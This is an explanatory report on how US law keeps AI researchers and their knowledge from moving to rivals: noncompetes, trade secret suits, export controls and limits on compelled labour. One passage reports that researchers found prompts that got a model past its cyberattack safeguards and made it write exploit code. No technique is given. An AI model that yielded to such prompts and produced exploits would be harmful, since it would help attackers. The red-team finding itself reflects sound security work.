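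Raymond Edwards was a tax manager in the Los Angeles office of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm. Under his contract, he could not do the same work for his recent clients for 18 months after leaving, or solicit any of the office's clients for a year. In 2002, as the firm collapsed after the Enron scandal, it sold part of its tax practice to the bank HSBC, which offered Edwards a job. Andersen would lift the noncompete only if he gave up his legal claims against the firm. When he refused, Andersen dismissed him without severance pay and HSBC withdrew its offer (Proskauer, *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP, 44 Cal. 4th 937 (2008)*).

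The California Supreme Court ruled that section 16600 prohibits every employee noncompete except those the code itself allows, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Supreme Court Leaves Intact Broad Prohibitions On Enforceability Of Non-compete Agreements* (2008). It also ruled that an employer may owe damages for harming someone's job prospects just by using an unenforceable noncompete (Proskauer, *Noncompetes Are D.O.A. In Calif*, 2008). In a footnote, the court declined to decide whether an employer could use a noncompete to protect trade secrets (TroyGould, 2018). A year after the ruling, a state appeals court doubted that any such exception still existed.

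### When researchers sell their shares

The most important exception, section 16601, covers people who sell a business. According to Justia's *2005 California Business and Professions Code Sections 16600-16607* (2005), anyone who sells the goodwill of a business or disposes of their whole ownership interest in a company can validly promise the buyer not to compete in the area where the business operated. Without this exception, a shopkeeper could sell a shop, open another next door and take back the old customers. Similar exceptions cover people leaving partnerships and limited liability companies.

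This exception could matter a great deal in a merger of AI labs because many researchers own shares in their employer. If one company bought the others, as in one variant of Bostrom's model, it could ask the founders to sign noncompetes as part of the sale, and it might try to get ordinary staff to sign them too.

Courts check whether the sale is genuine. In 1984 a California appeals court refused to enforce the Bosley Medical Group's noncompete against a doctor it had made buy 9 percent of its stock, because the purchase was a way to get around the ban. In 1992 another court enforced a noncompete against a Vacco Industries executive who had sold a 3 percent stake for $500,000. A court would probably enforce one against an AI lab's founders if they sold their shares, but it might not against a researcher with a tiny shareholding, even one worth millions of dollars. Section 16601 only permits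 a noncompete, so the researcher would still have to agree to one.

### Agreements signed in other states

Two laws in force since 1 January 2024 strengthened the ban. One added a sentence to section 16600 requiring courts to read it broadly, in line with Edwards (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 16600*). The same law made it unlawful to put a noncompete in an employment contract and required employers to tell affected staff by 14 February 2024 that their noncompetes were void. A void noncompete can still deter employees from joining a competitor if they don't know it is void. *Noncompete Agreements in the US Labor Force* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2021) found that noncompetes are common even in states that do not enforce them.

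The other law, section 16600.5, makes a void noncompete unenforceable no matter where or when the employee signed it. An employer who tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, and the worker can sue for damages and legal fees. In theory, an engineer who signed a noncompete in Texas could escape it by taking a job in San Francisco.

Courts in other states don't have to apply California's ban. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the betting company DraftKings, had signed a one-year noncompete under Massachusetts law. In 2024 he moved to Los Angeles to join a rival and argued that California law now protected him. That September, a federal appeals court rejected his argument and upheld an order barring him from competing anywhere in the United States, including California. If a government moved its merged lab to a secure site outside California, researchers who later returned to the state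 could likewise be held to noncompetes they had signed.

### What still binds someone who leaves

Almost every AI lab makes its staff sign a confidentiality agreement. California courts enforce these agreements unless they are so broad that they would keep the person from working in the field at all. FindLaw's *Trade Secret Developments in California* quotes a section of the state's Labor Code under which whatever an employee acquires because of the job, apart from pay, belongs to the employer.

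Trade secret law protects valuable information from misuse, even without a contract, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An exact training recipe can remain a trade secret even when a researcher carries it only in memory. Knowledge of failures can also qualify. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which California adopted with some changes, gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work.

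General skill and experience belong to the employee. In AI, the schedule of settings that a lab used to train one model would probably count as a trade secret, while the ability to guess why a training run is faltering would count as skill. Some knowledge is harder to classify. For example, a researcher who learned from a secret experiment that a method fails on large models may later remember the result only as a feeling that the method isn't worth trying.

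Stealing trade secrets can also be a crime. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 punishes it with up to 10 years in prison, or up to 15 if the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

### Inevitable disclosure

In some states, an employer that suspects a former employee will use its trade secrets, but has no evidence, can invoke a doctrine called inevitable disclosure. If the new job is so similar to the old one that the person is bound to use the secrets, a judge can block the job, even if the employee never signed a noncompete and copied nothing. The standard example is PepsiCo v. Redmond, a 1995 decision cited in Mondaq's *How Far Can Employers Go To Protect Their Trade Secrets*. A federal appeals court barred a PepsiCo manager who knew the company's marketing plans from working at Quaker, a rival drinks maker, for several months.

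California rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine on 12 September 2002 in Whyte v. Schlage Lock. Douglas Whyte, a vice-president at the lock manufacturer Schlage, handled sales to Home Depot, which accounted for 38 percent of Schlage's business. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete. Whyte accepted a job at a close competitor and kept attending important Schlage meetings before he told anyone he was leaving, according to WilmerHale's *Narrowing of Trade Secret Protection under California Law*. He seemed very likely to use what he knew, but the appeals court saw no evidence that he had done so and refused to presume it. It reasoned that the doctrine would turn a confidentiality agreement into a noncompete that the employee had never agreed to.

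The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 takes a similar approach. Judges cannot use it to stop someone from taking a job. They can put conditions on the job, but only if there is evidence of threatened misuse of trade secrets beyond the fact that the person knows them.

A company that sues departing employees on suspicion alone may also have to pay their legal costs. Proskauer's *FLIR Sys., Inc. v. Parrish, 174 Cal. App. 4th 1270 (2009)* describes two officers of Indigo Systems, a maker of infrared sensors, who stayed after FLIR bought it for $185 million in 2004. When they left to start their own business, FLIR sued them over secrets it feared they would misuse. The judge found that FLIR had sued in bad faith and ordered it to pay about $1.6 million of their legal costs.

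### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tested these rules twice. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who was about to join OpenAI, and accused him of stealing its "entire code base", as Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported. Li denies wrongdoing.

On 2 September a judge gave Li three business days to surrender his devices and online accounts for inspection. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) also barred him from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. The ban was as strict as a noncompete while it lasted, but the judge based it on Li's confidentiality agreement and on evidence about files. OpenAI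 says that Li never worked for it. xAI's suit against him was still open in June 2026.

xAI did much worse against OpenAI itself, which it sued on 24 September 2025 after eight employees had left for the rival. OpenAI's lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), argued that the complaint relied on inevitable disclosure under another name. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026. xAI alleged, for example, that one engineer had sent source code to a personal device shortly after accepting an OpenAI job. At a hearing described in Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*, Lin said that holding OpenAI responsible for this came close to "imposing liability based on mere possession". She accepted that xAI might have a claim against "a couple of its former employees", according to the Daily Journal.

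xAI tried again in March, this time concentrating on a presentation that Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. It argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, a method of training a model by rewarding good results, and wanted Li because he understood xAI's methods. On 15 June Lin dismissed the suit for good. Asking candidates about their past work is routine, she wrote, and a different ruling could expose employers to lawsuits whenever they did it, as reported in Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). A lab can therefore hire someone because a rival trained them well, provided it doesn't push them to reveal secrets.

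Lin never had to decide whether any xAI method had ended up in an OpenAI model. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* identifies this as one of the hardest things to prove in such cases, because nobody can tell from a model's weights which researcher suggested which training method. To prove it, xAI would have needed OpenAI's code, experiment logs and messages, and a court normally orders a company to hand these over only after the suit has survived a motion to dismiss.

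### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded a startup in China called Zhisuan and told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's systems, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reported.

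If that boast was true, Ding could have left with his skill and founded the same company. The charges concerned the documents, 105 of which the government called trade secrets. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In the ruling, he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

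On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding was also ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*), though Business Today puts the fine at $25,000. In October, while Ding was appealing, the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions covered five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

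The case provides little evidence about marginal leakage. Prosecutors had documents showing that Zhisuan planned to copy and improve on Google's platform, but not that it had built one. The law was also too slow to be a strong deterrent, since several generations of AI models became outdated in the two and a half years between Ding's indictment and his sentence. The prospect of prison probably discourages some people from copying files, but it won't stop a secret from spreading once someone has passed it on.

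### A researcher who crosses the street

Suppose a researcher leaves a merged lab in San Francisco for a nearby startup that also trains models. She worked on reinforcement learning for three years and signed the usual confidentiality agreement. None of her work was classified, so federal secrecy law does not apply.

| What she brings | Whether the lab could stop it |
| --- | --- |
| Files on a laptop | Yes. A judge can order her to return them and keep her off related work until they are gone. |
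| Exact settings she remembers | Yes in law, but the lab needs evidence that she has disclosed or used them, or is about to. |
| Knowledge that a method failed | Possibly in law. In practice she can avoid the method without telling anyone why. |
| Skill at running experiments | No. |
| Colleagues who want to follow her | Mostly no, unless she uses confidential information to recruit them. |

The lab could question her before she left, remind her in writing of the agreements she had signed, and send the startup a warning letter. It could also check whether she had downloaded anything unusual in her last weeks, since many such cases begin with suspicious downloads. It could not delay her first day just because the two jobs were similar, and if it sued without evidence, it might have to pay her legal fees, as FLIR did in its case. The startup could ask about her past work in an interview, but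 it would be foolish to ask for the lab's settings.

She would also lose any unvested shares. These can be worth very large sums in AI, so they might keep her at the lab longer than any legal threat would.

California law therefore protects explicit knowledge reasonably well but hardly protects tacit knowledge. A merged lab would have the same rights as any other employer but more reason to enforce them, because it would lose more than it gained when researchers changed jobs. When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic today, OpenAI can expect to hire someone from Anthropic before long. A merged lab would have no domestic rival of its size to hire from.

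### Paid leave at Google DeepMind

Google can use noncompete agreements in Britain that it can't use in California. British courts enforce a noncompete if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business. Employers there also use garden leave, a notice period during which the employee stays at home on full pay and may not work for anyone else.

Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some staff who worked on Gemini models at Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab, had six-month noncompetes, and that some senior researchers had to wait a year before joining a competitor. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff were contacting him in despair about how to escape these terms, and urged people not to sign them. In November 2025 the British government published options for reform, including limiting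 how long noncompetes could last and banning them altogether.

A year's wait, like the delays Qian and Zippe went through, would make a researcher's knowledge of particular models and settings obsolete sooner than their judgment. But their judgment might also suffer from a year without experiments.

Paid leave is also affordable. If 200 researchers left a merged lab each year and each earned $1 million, paying them to stay at home for a year would cost $200 million, far less than the lab spends on chips. Paid leave might cause less resentment than an unpaid ban. However, a Californian lab could not simply copy DeepMind. It can forbid people to compete while it employs them, but if a researcher had plainly quit, a court might well treat a year's compulsory notice as a noncompete.

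### Whether noncompetes keep people in place

The ban owes much of its fame to *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), in which law professor Ronald Gilson compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology corridor outside Boston. Both had strong universities and plenty of military research money, but Silicon Valley pulled ahead in the 1980s. AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies, had credited its open culture, in which engineers changed jobs often and took ideas with them. Gilson argued that the law had made this culture possible, since Massachusetts enforced noncompetes and California did not. Californian companies all gained from being able to hire one another's engineers, even though each wanted to keep its own.

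Comparing two regions can't separate the effect of the law from other differences between them. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, used better data from a monthly government survey that asks people whether they still work for the same employer. They looked at college-educated men in the computer industry between 1994 and 2001. The share who changed employers in a given month was about 0.8 percentage points higher in Silicon Valley, or 40 percent above the sample average. Computer workers elsewhere in California changed employers about as often as those in the Valley, which suggests that state law mattered more than local culture. But Californians in other industries changed jobs no more often than people in other states, although the ban covered them too. The ban may therefore matter mostly in fields where companies compete for fast-changing skills,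 as AI labs do.

Michigan provides stronger evidence because its legislators apparently repealed a ban on noncompetes by accident. The ban dated from 1905, and an antitrust law passed in 1985 removed it. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) tracks inventors through their patents and counts a move when an inventor's next patent belongs to a different company. After the repeal, inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by about 8 percent relative to states that still did not enforce noncompetes.

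If 100 inventors would have moved under the old law, in other words, around 92 still did. The fall was larger among inventors who worked in narrow technical fields or whose skills were specific to their employer, and many frontier AI researchers fit that description. Patents miss anyone who changed jobs and never patented again, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. A change in the opposite direction gave a similar result. When Hawaii banned noncompetes for technology workers in 2015, their mobility rose by 11 percent, according to Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) in *Locked In?*

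Noncompetes can also drive people out of a state. *Regional Disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) used the same Michigan accident to show that once employers there could enforce noncompetes, inventors became more likely to move to states where employers could not. The effect was strongest among the inventors a lab would least want to lose, those whose patents had the most influence and who worked with the most colleagues.

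None of these studies measured what knowledge workers took to their new employers or how soon those employers used it. The workers in them also had many possible employers nearby, which AI researchers would no longer have after a full merger.

### Whether Congress could override California

The Federal Trade Commission proposed a nationwide ban on noncompetes in January 2023 and adopted it in April 2024, estimating that 30 million Americans, about one worker in five, had signed a noncompete. Ryan, a Texas tax consultancy, sued. On 20 August 2024, two weeks before the ban was due to take effect, a federal judge struck it down nationwide, ruling that Congress had not given the commission the power to impose it. The commission, by then under new leadership, dropped its appeal in September 2025. It still challenges individual noncompetes, but the rules vary by state.

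Congress could allow or ban noncompetes nationwide, because the Constitution gives it power over interstate commerce and a valid federal statute prevails over a conflicting state law. A law setting up a merged lab could make noncompetes with its staff enforceable everywhere, including California, or could impose a year's paid leave on everyone who left. A president would find this much harder to do alone. An executive order normally can't override a state's contract law without some authority from Congress, and the commission's rule failed because it lacked such authority.

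If Congress overrode California's ban, it would be reversing its own policy. In the Defend Trade Secrets Act, Congress barred judges from issuing orders that conflict with state laws like California's. Silicon Valley companies might also object, since many grew by hiring from competitors.

A national noncompete would work better against startups inside the United States than against labs abroad, because an American judge could order both the researcher and the startup to comply. Michigan's inventors could escape by moving to another state, but under a national rule, researchers who wanted to keep building frontier models outside the merged lab would have to leave the country or wait. Most would probably wait, since emigrating is a much bigger step than moving to California. The rule wouldn't reach the few who left, and if the Michigan pattern held, they would include some of the best.

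## The June 2026 order on foreign nationals at Anthropic, and federal power over researchers

The federal government has powers over researchers that no private employer has. It used one on 12 June 2026, when an export control order barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from the company's two newest models. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, and the government lifted the last of the controls 18 days later. An order like this can drive out researchers who never meant to leave. Federal law can also forbid researchers who leave from revealing much of what they know, but it can rarely make them stay in a job. It is mostly unenforceable once they live in a country that won't cooperate with American courts.

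### How the order came and went

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 only to selected partners who defend computer systems. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and Mythos 5 has fewer. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, he forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

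Lutnick did not describe the danger in his letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the administration feared that hostile hackers could bypass the safeguards too.

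The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that they used the export control as a last resort after the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop new releases across the industry. Anthropic later tested eight other models, some much weaker than Fable 5, and all eight could write the same exploit code. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in a statute.

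Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut everyone out. Officials had given it less than 90 minutes, according to a New York Times report summarized in longform.social's *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026). Employees were confused, and many came to believe the administration was singling out their company. Staff elsewhere worried too. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) relays a report that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to his staff that weekend to say OpenAI had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere.

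On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 without a license. It did not change the rules for Fable 5, so for four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could lawfully use the version with fewer safeguards but not the version built for the public. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, and had promised the government earlier access to future models.

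### Deemed exports

The order reached people inside the United States through the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled code to an Indian colleague, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule does not cover U.S. citizens or permanent residents, whom the law does not count as foreign persons.

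People have gone to prison under the equivalent rule for military technology. John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with data from an Air Force drone project. In 2009 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

Nobody had applied the idea to an AI model before, and lawyers doubted that it fit. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department told companies that using software over the internet is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military intelligence services in particular countries,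 such as China and Russia, to restrict people of every nationality.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also points out that the deemed export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. It adds that a person who types a question into Fable 5 sees even less of how the model works. The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, which left little for a judge to decide.

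These doubts help customers more than researchers. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits a model's weights best, because they are the technology itself. Customers can use the model without the weights leaving Anthropic's servers, so a control on the weights alone would fall on employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. A better-drafted June order would therefore leave the public alone and restrict the people whose departure would matter most. Rozenshtein adds that such an order could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

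An order of this kind can keep people from gaining new knowledge but can't remove what they have already learned. After the June 2026 order, Anthropic's foreign engineers still knew how they had helped to build Fable 5.

### From exclusion to emigration

If the order had lasted a year, a researcher barred from using the newest model would have had little to do on a team whose job was to improve it. The lab could have applied for a license for her, moved her to older models, or let her go. If it let her go and she held an H-1B, a common temporary visa for skilled workers, she would have had 60 days to find another employer or leave the country.

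In 2026, a foreign researcher excluded by the order on Anthropic could have tried Google or OpenAI, which were under no such order. After a forced merger, every frontier lab in the country would be under the same rule, and she would have to give up frontier work or do it abroad, even if she wanted to stay in California permanently.

Visa rules could push in the same direction. Rahman (2026) reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that the administration has proposed ending the 60-day period. The administration has also suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other companies from a program that many foreign workers go through on the way to permanent residence. Anthropic told investors in October that its political positions might lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Companies must disclose such risks before they sell shares,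 and Anthropic was not reporting that any such action had happened.

No known resignation followed the June order. Eighteen days is too short for most people to find a new job, let alone a new country, so this is weak evidence of what a permanent rule would do. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that labs could vet individuals by the risk each one poses and still recruit from abroad. That would exclude far fewer people than a rule based on citizenship, and the government would have some reason to think the people it excluded were dangerous, which it did not have under the June order.

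### How many researchers are foreign nationals

The big labs do not publish the citizenship of their research staff. The nearest official number for Anthropic, given in Rahman's report, is the 219 workers for whom the immigration service approved H-1B visas between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. This is a poor guide to the makeup of its research staff because it includes people in other jobs and people who have since left or become permanent residents, and it leaves out everyone on a different visa.

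Studies of where researchers come from give a rough upper limit on the share who are foreign nationals. MacroPolo, an American research group, traced the backgrounds of researchers with papers at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top researchers at American institutions, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States, so about 63 percent had taken it abroad. A list that circulated in July 2025 named 44 people on Meta's superintelligence team and showed about half as coming from China.

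Many of these people have since become permanent residents or citizens. If one to two thirds of MacroPolo's 63 percent still held temporary visas, applying the June order to every lab would have covered 21 to 42 percent of researchers. The true share could lie outside that range, because those fractions are guesses and many NeurIPS authors are academics.

A state project would exclude more people than the June order did, because a 1995 executive order restricts security clearances to US citizens. Agencies can give foreigners with rare expertise limited access to classified information, but they rarely do.

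| Status | Did the June order cover them? | Could they get a clearance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US citizen | No | Yes, after an investigation |
| Permanent resident | No | No, apart from rare limited access |
| Holder of a temporary visa | Yes | No, apart from rare limited access |

If a merged lab required every researcher to hold a clearance, foreign nationals would lose their positions, whether they had been permanent residents for 15 years or had arrived last spring. The Cairo Review predicts that clearances will become part of how the government supervises AI labs, even if the labs stay private.

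A government can exempt people it needs from the rule. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942, and until that October the government had classed him as an enemy alien. The Manhattan Project made such exceptions because its leaders knew which people they couldn't do without. An AI project could exempt a few dozen famous researchers too, but it might not exempt the less famous ones who keep the training runs going.

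### What the government can forbid people to tell

Classification is the most obvious way to stop a researcher from talking, but it mostly doesn't apply to private research. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets officials classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. That excludes a training method that Anthropic developed with its own money. A merger might change this, since the government could then argue that it controlled the lab's knowledge. Lawyers would probably dispute whether supervising a private company counts as control.

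The rule for nuclear weapons is stronger. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, all data on the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel is secret from the moment anyone creates it until the government decides otherwise. Someone who works out a bomb design at home may not share it, even if they have never seen classified material.

This rule has had one serious court test. In March 1979 a federal judge stopped The Progressive, a small magazine, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from interviews and public sources. While the magazine appealed, a newspaper in Wisconsin printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court has ruled on whether the rule is constitutional.

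Congress could also declare some AI methods secret from their creation. The law would have to describe those methods precisely enough for researchers to tell what it covered. Much of the basic knowledge is already in published papers and open-weight models. A narrow law, such as one covering the training recipes of models above some threshold, would be easier to defend in court but would protect less.

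Secrecy agreements depend less on what kind of information is involved. When Frank Snepp joined the CIA, he promised to publish nothing about the agency without approval, and this duty to submit manuscripts lasts for life. After serving in Saigon, he published a book on the fall of South Vietnam without asking. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. In Snepp v. United States (1980), the Supreme Court still made him hand over everything he earned from the book, because he had broken the trust placed in him.

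A merged lab could ask its staff for the same promise, and most of those who stayed would sign. But someone who resigned on the day of the merger would not have signed, and would owe duties only to their old employer, under the confidentiality agreements and trade secret law that Californian courts already enforce. The government would therefore have its strongest legal hold over the people who had agreed to work for it. Snepp's penalty, the loss of his royalties, would also have little effect on a researcher who published nothing and explained a method to new colleagues at a whiteboard.

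Export law can apply to a conversation at a whiteboard, and a willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison. But the June order named two models and no methods, so it gave the department no obvious control over what Anthropic's staff said about training. Export law also exempts technology that anyone has made freely available to the public. As a result, a researcher who privately described a controlled method to one foreign company could be committing a crime, while one who posted it online would probably not be violating export law, though the lab could still sue. Posting the method could do more harm than the private disclosure if small groups can test it, as with Zippe's centrifuge.

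The First Amendment also makes this gap hard to close. In the 1990s a graduate student, Daniel Bernstein, challenged export rules that required him to get a license before posting encryption code online. A federal appeals panel sided with him in 1999. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing.

### Whether the government can make people stay

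The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865, also forbids involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. The Supreme Court applied this ban to ordinary jobs in cases about peonage, which is forcing people to work off a debt. Alonzo Bailey, a Black farmhand in Alabama, took a $15 advance on a one-year contract and left after little more than a month. Alabama law treated leaving without repaying the advance as evidence of fraud, and the state convicted him. In Bailey v. Alabama (1911), the Court struck down the law because a state may not use criminal punishment to make someone carry out a labor contract. In Pollock v. Williams (1944), it struck down a similar Florida law and explained that the freedom to change employers is a worker's main defense against bad treatment.

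The rule that protects Bailey also protects an AI researcher with millions of dollars in shares. The government could not jail a researcher for resigning from a merged lab, even one who had signed a five-year contract. It could demand damages or take back a bonus. It could perhaps also forbid the researcher to work for a rival, since the researcher could still take other jobs.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, does not get around this. The Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two powers the act gives the president over companies. The president can make a company accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. The first power applies to "contracts or orders (other than contracts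 of employment)", so the president could order a lab to serve the Pentagon first, but couldn't use that power to order an engineer to keep working there.

The allocation clause does not repeat the exception, so a government lawyer might argue that a researcher's labor is a service the government can allocate. That argument looks weak, because presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War and no statute can override the Thirteenth Amendment. Congress had extended the act only through September 2026, so any later use would depend on its renewal.

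During the Second World War the government came closer to tying people to their jobs. In April 1943 the War Manpower Commission restricted job changes for about 27 million workers in essential industries. A worker who wanted to move to a better-paid job needed a certificate of release. If the worker didn't have one, other essential employers generally had to wait 60 days to hire them. The commission enforced the rule through employers and did not force anyone back to work. In 1944 President Roosevelt asked Congress for a law that would let the government assign civilians to jobs. The House passed a version in 1945, but it failed in the Senate even though the war was still going on.

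Military service is the main exception to the rule against forced labor. The Supreme Court held in 1918 that conscription is not involuntary servitude, and in 1950 Congress created a special draft for doctors. Congress could in theory draft AI researchers and assign them to a laboratory. The Army did something like this at Los Alamos, where it posted drafted soldiers with technical training. One of them, the machinist David Greenglass, passed sketches of the bomb to Julius Rosenberg's spy ring. Most of the others were loyal, but leaks would be a greater concern in a laboratory full of people who had refused to join it.

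Los Alamos did let a civilian leave. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team, decided in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb program and that he no longer had a reason to work on one. Security officers suspected him of spying but let him return to Liverpool, on condition that he not tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He turned to medical physics and kept the secrets, so no other bomb program gained from his departure.

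### When a researcher goes abroad

The government has somewhat more power over travel than over work. In 1979 the State Department revoked the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer living in West Germany who had set out to expose the agency's officers around the world. The Supreme Court upheld the revocation on national security grounds in Haig v. Agee (1981). Officials could probably do the same to a researcher who planned to take classified methods to a foreign lab. Revoking the passport of someone who merely disliked the merger and knew nothing classified would be harder to justify.

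Agee carried on with passports from Grenada and then Nicaragua, and eventually ran a travel business in Cuba. Losing a passport causes the most trouble for someone who is still in the United States. It can tie someone already abroad more closely to their host country, as it did David Bohm in Brazil. Officials revoked Edward Snowden's passport in 2013 after he leaked National Security Agency documents, and he has lived in Russia ever since.

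The government can sometimes stop foreign researchers from leaving the country, even though they do not travel on American passports. Immigration regulations let officials prevent foreigners from leaving if they hold defense secrets and seem likely to disclose them. Officials used similar rules for the detentions of the 1950s. Applying the current rules to hundreds of AI researchers would probably also deter future recruits.

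American law does restrict some work that citizens and permanent residents do abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required them to get a license before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, wherever they worked. ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. That year, Congress also barred people who had held certain intelligence jobs from working for foreign governments for 30 months after leaving. A law creating a merged AI lab could include a similar ban.

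Such rules work well on people who expect to come home or whose employer does business in America, but slowly on everyone else. In 2016, three former American intelligence and military operatives joined a company in the United Arab Emirates and helped it build tools for breaking into phones. By the time they agreed in 2021 to pay about $1.7 million between them to avoid prosecution for hacking and export offenses, the Emirates had been using their skills for years.

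The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Russia. Even friendly countries often refuse to extradite people for political offenses, and some treat espionage as one. When the government cannot extradite someone, it can still pursue any assets they have left within its reach. When Snowden published a memoir in 2019 without submitting it for review, the government relied on the Snepp decision and won a judgment for more than $5 million of his earnings. It could claim that money from Macmillan, his American publisher, even though it could not bring Snowden back.

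Leaks of knowledge would also be hard to prove. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as machines with serial numbers that inspectors can count. There is no comparable way to track a training method that a researcher remembers. Proving where a lab got an idea is already hard when both companies are in California, and American investigators could not order a lab in Beijing to open its records.

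Researchers can legally resign from almost any job, but their duty to keep its secrets continues after they leave and can last for life. Like California trade secret law, the federal rules protect files and exact settings much better than they protect skill.

The law is weakest against foreign researchers whom the government has excluded. If such a researcher goes home, the United States cannot revoke her passport, and its rules on what Americans may do abroad do not apply to her. Passing on a controlled method would still be illegal, but she might never return to a place where anyone could enforce the law.

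## How AI lab staff responded to military demands in 2026

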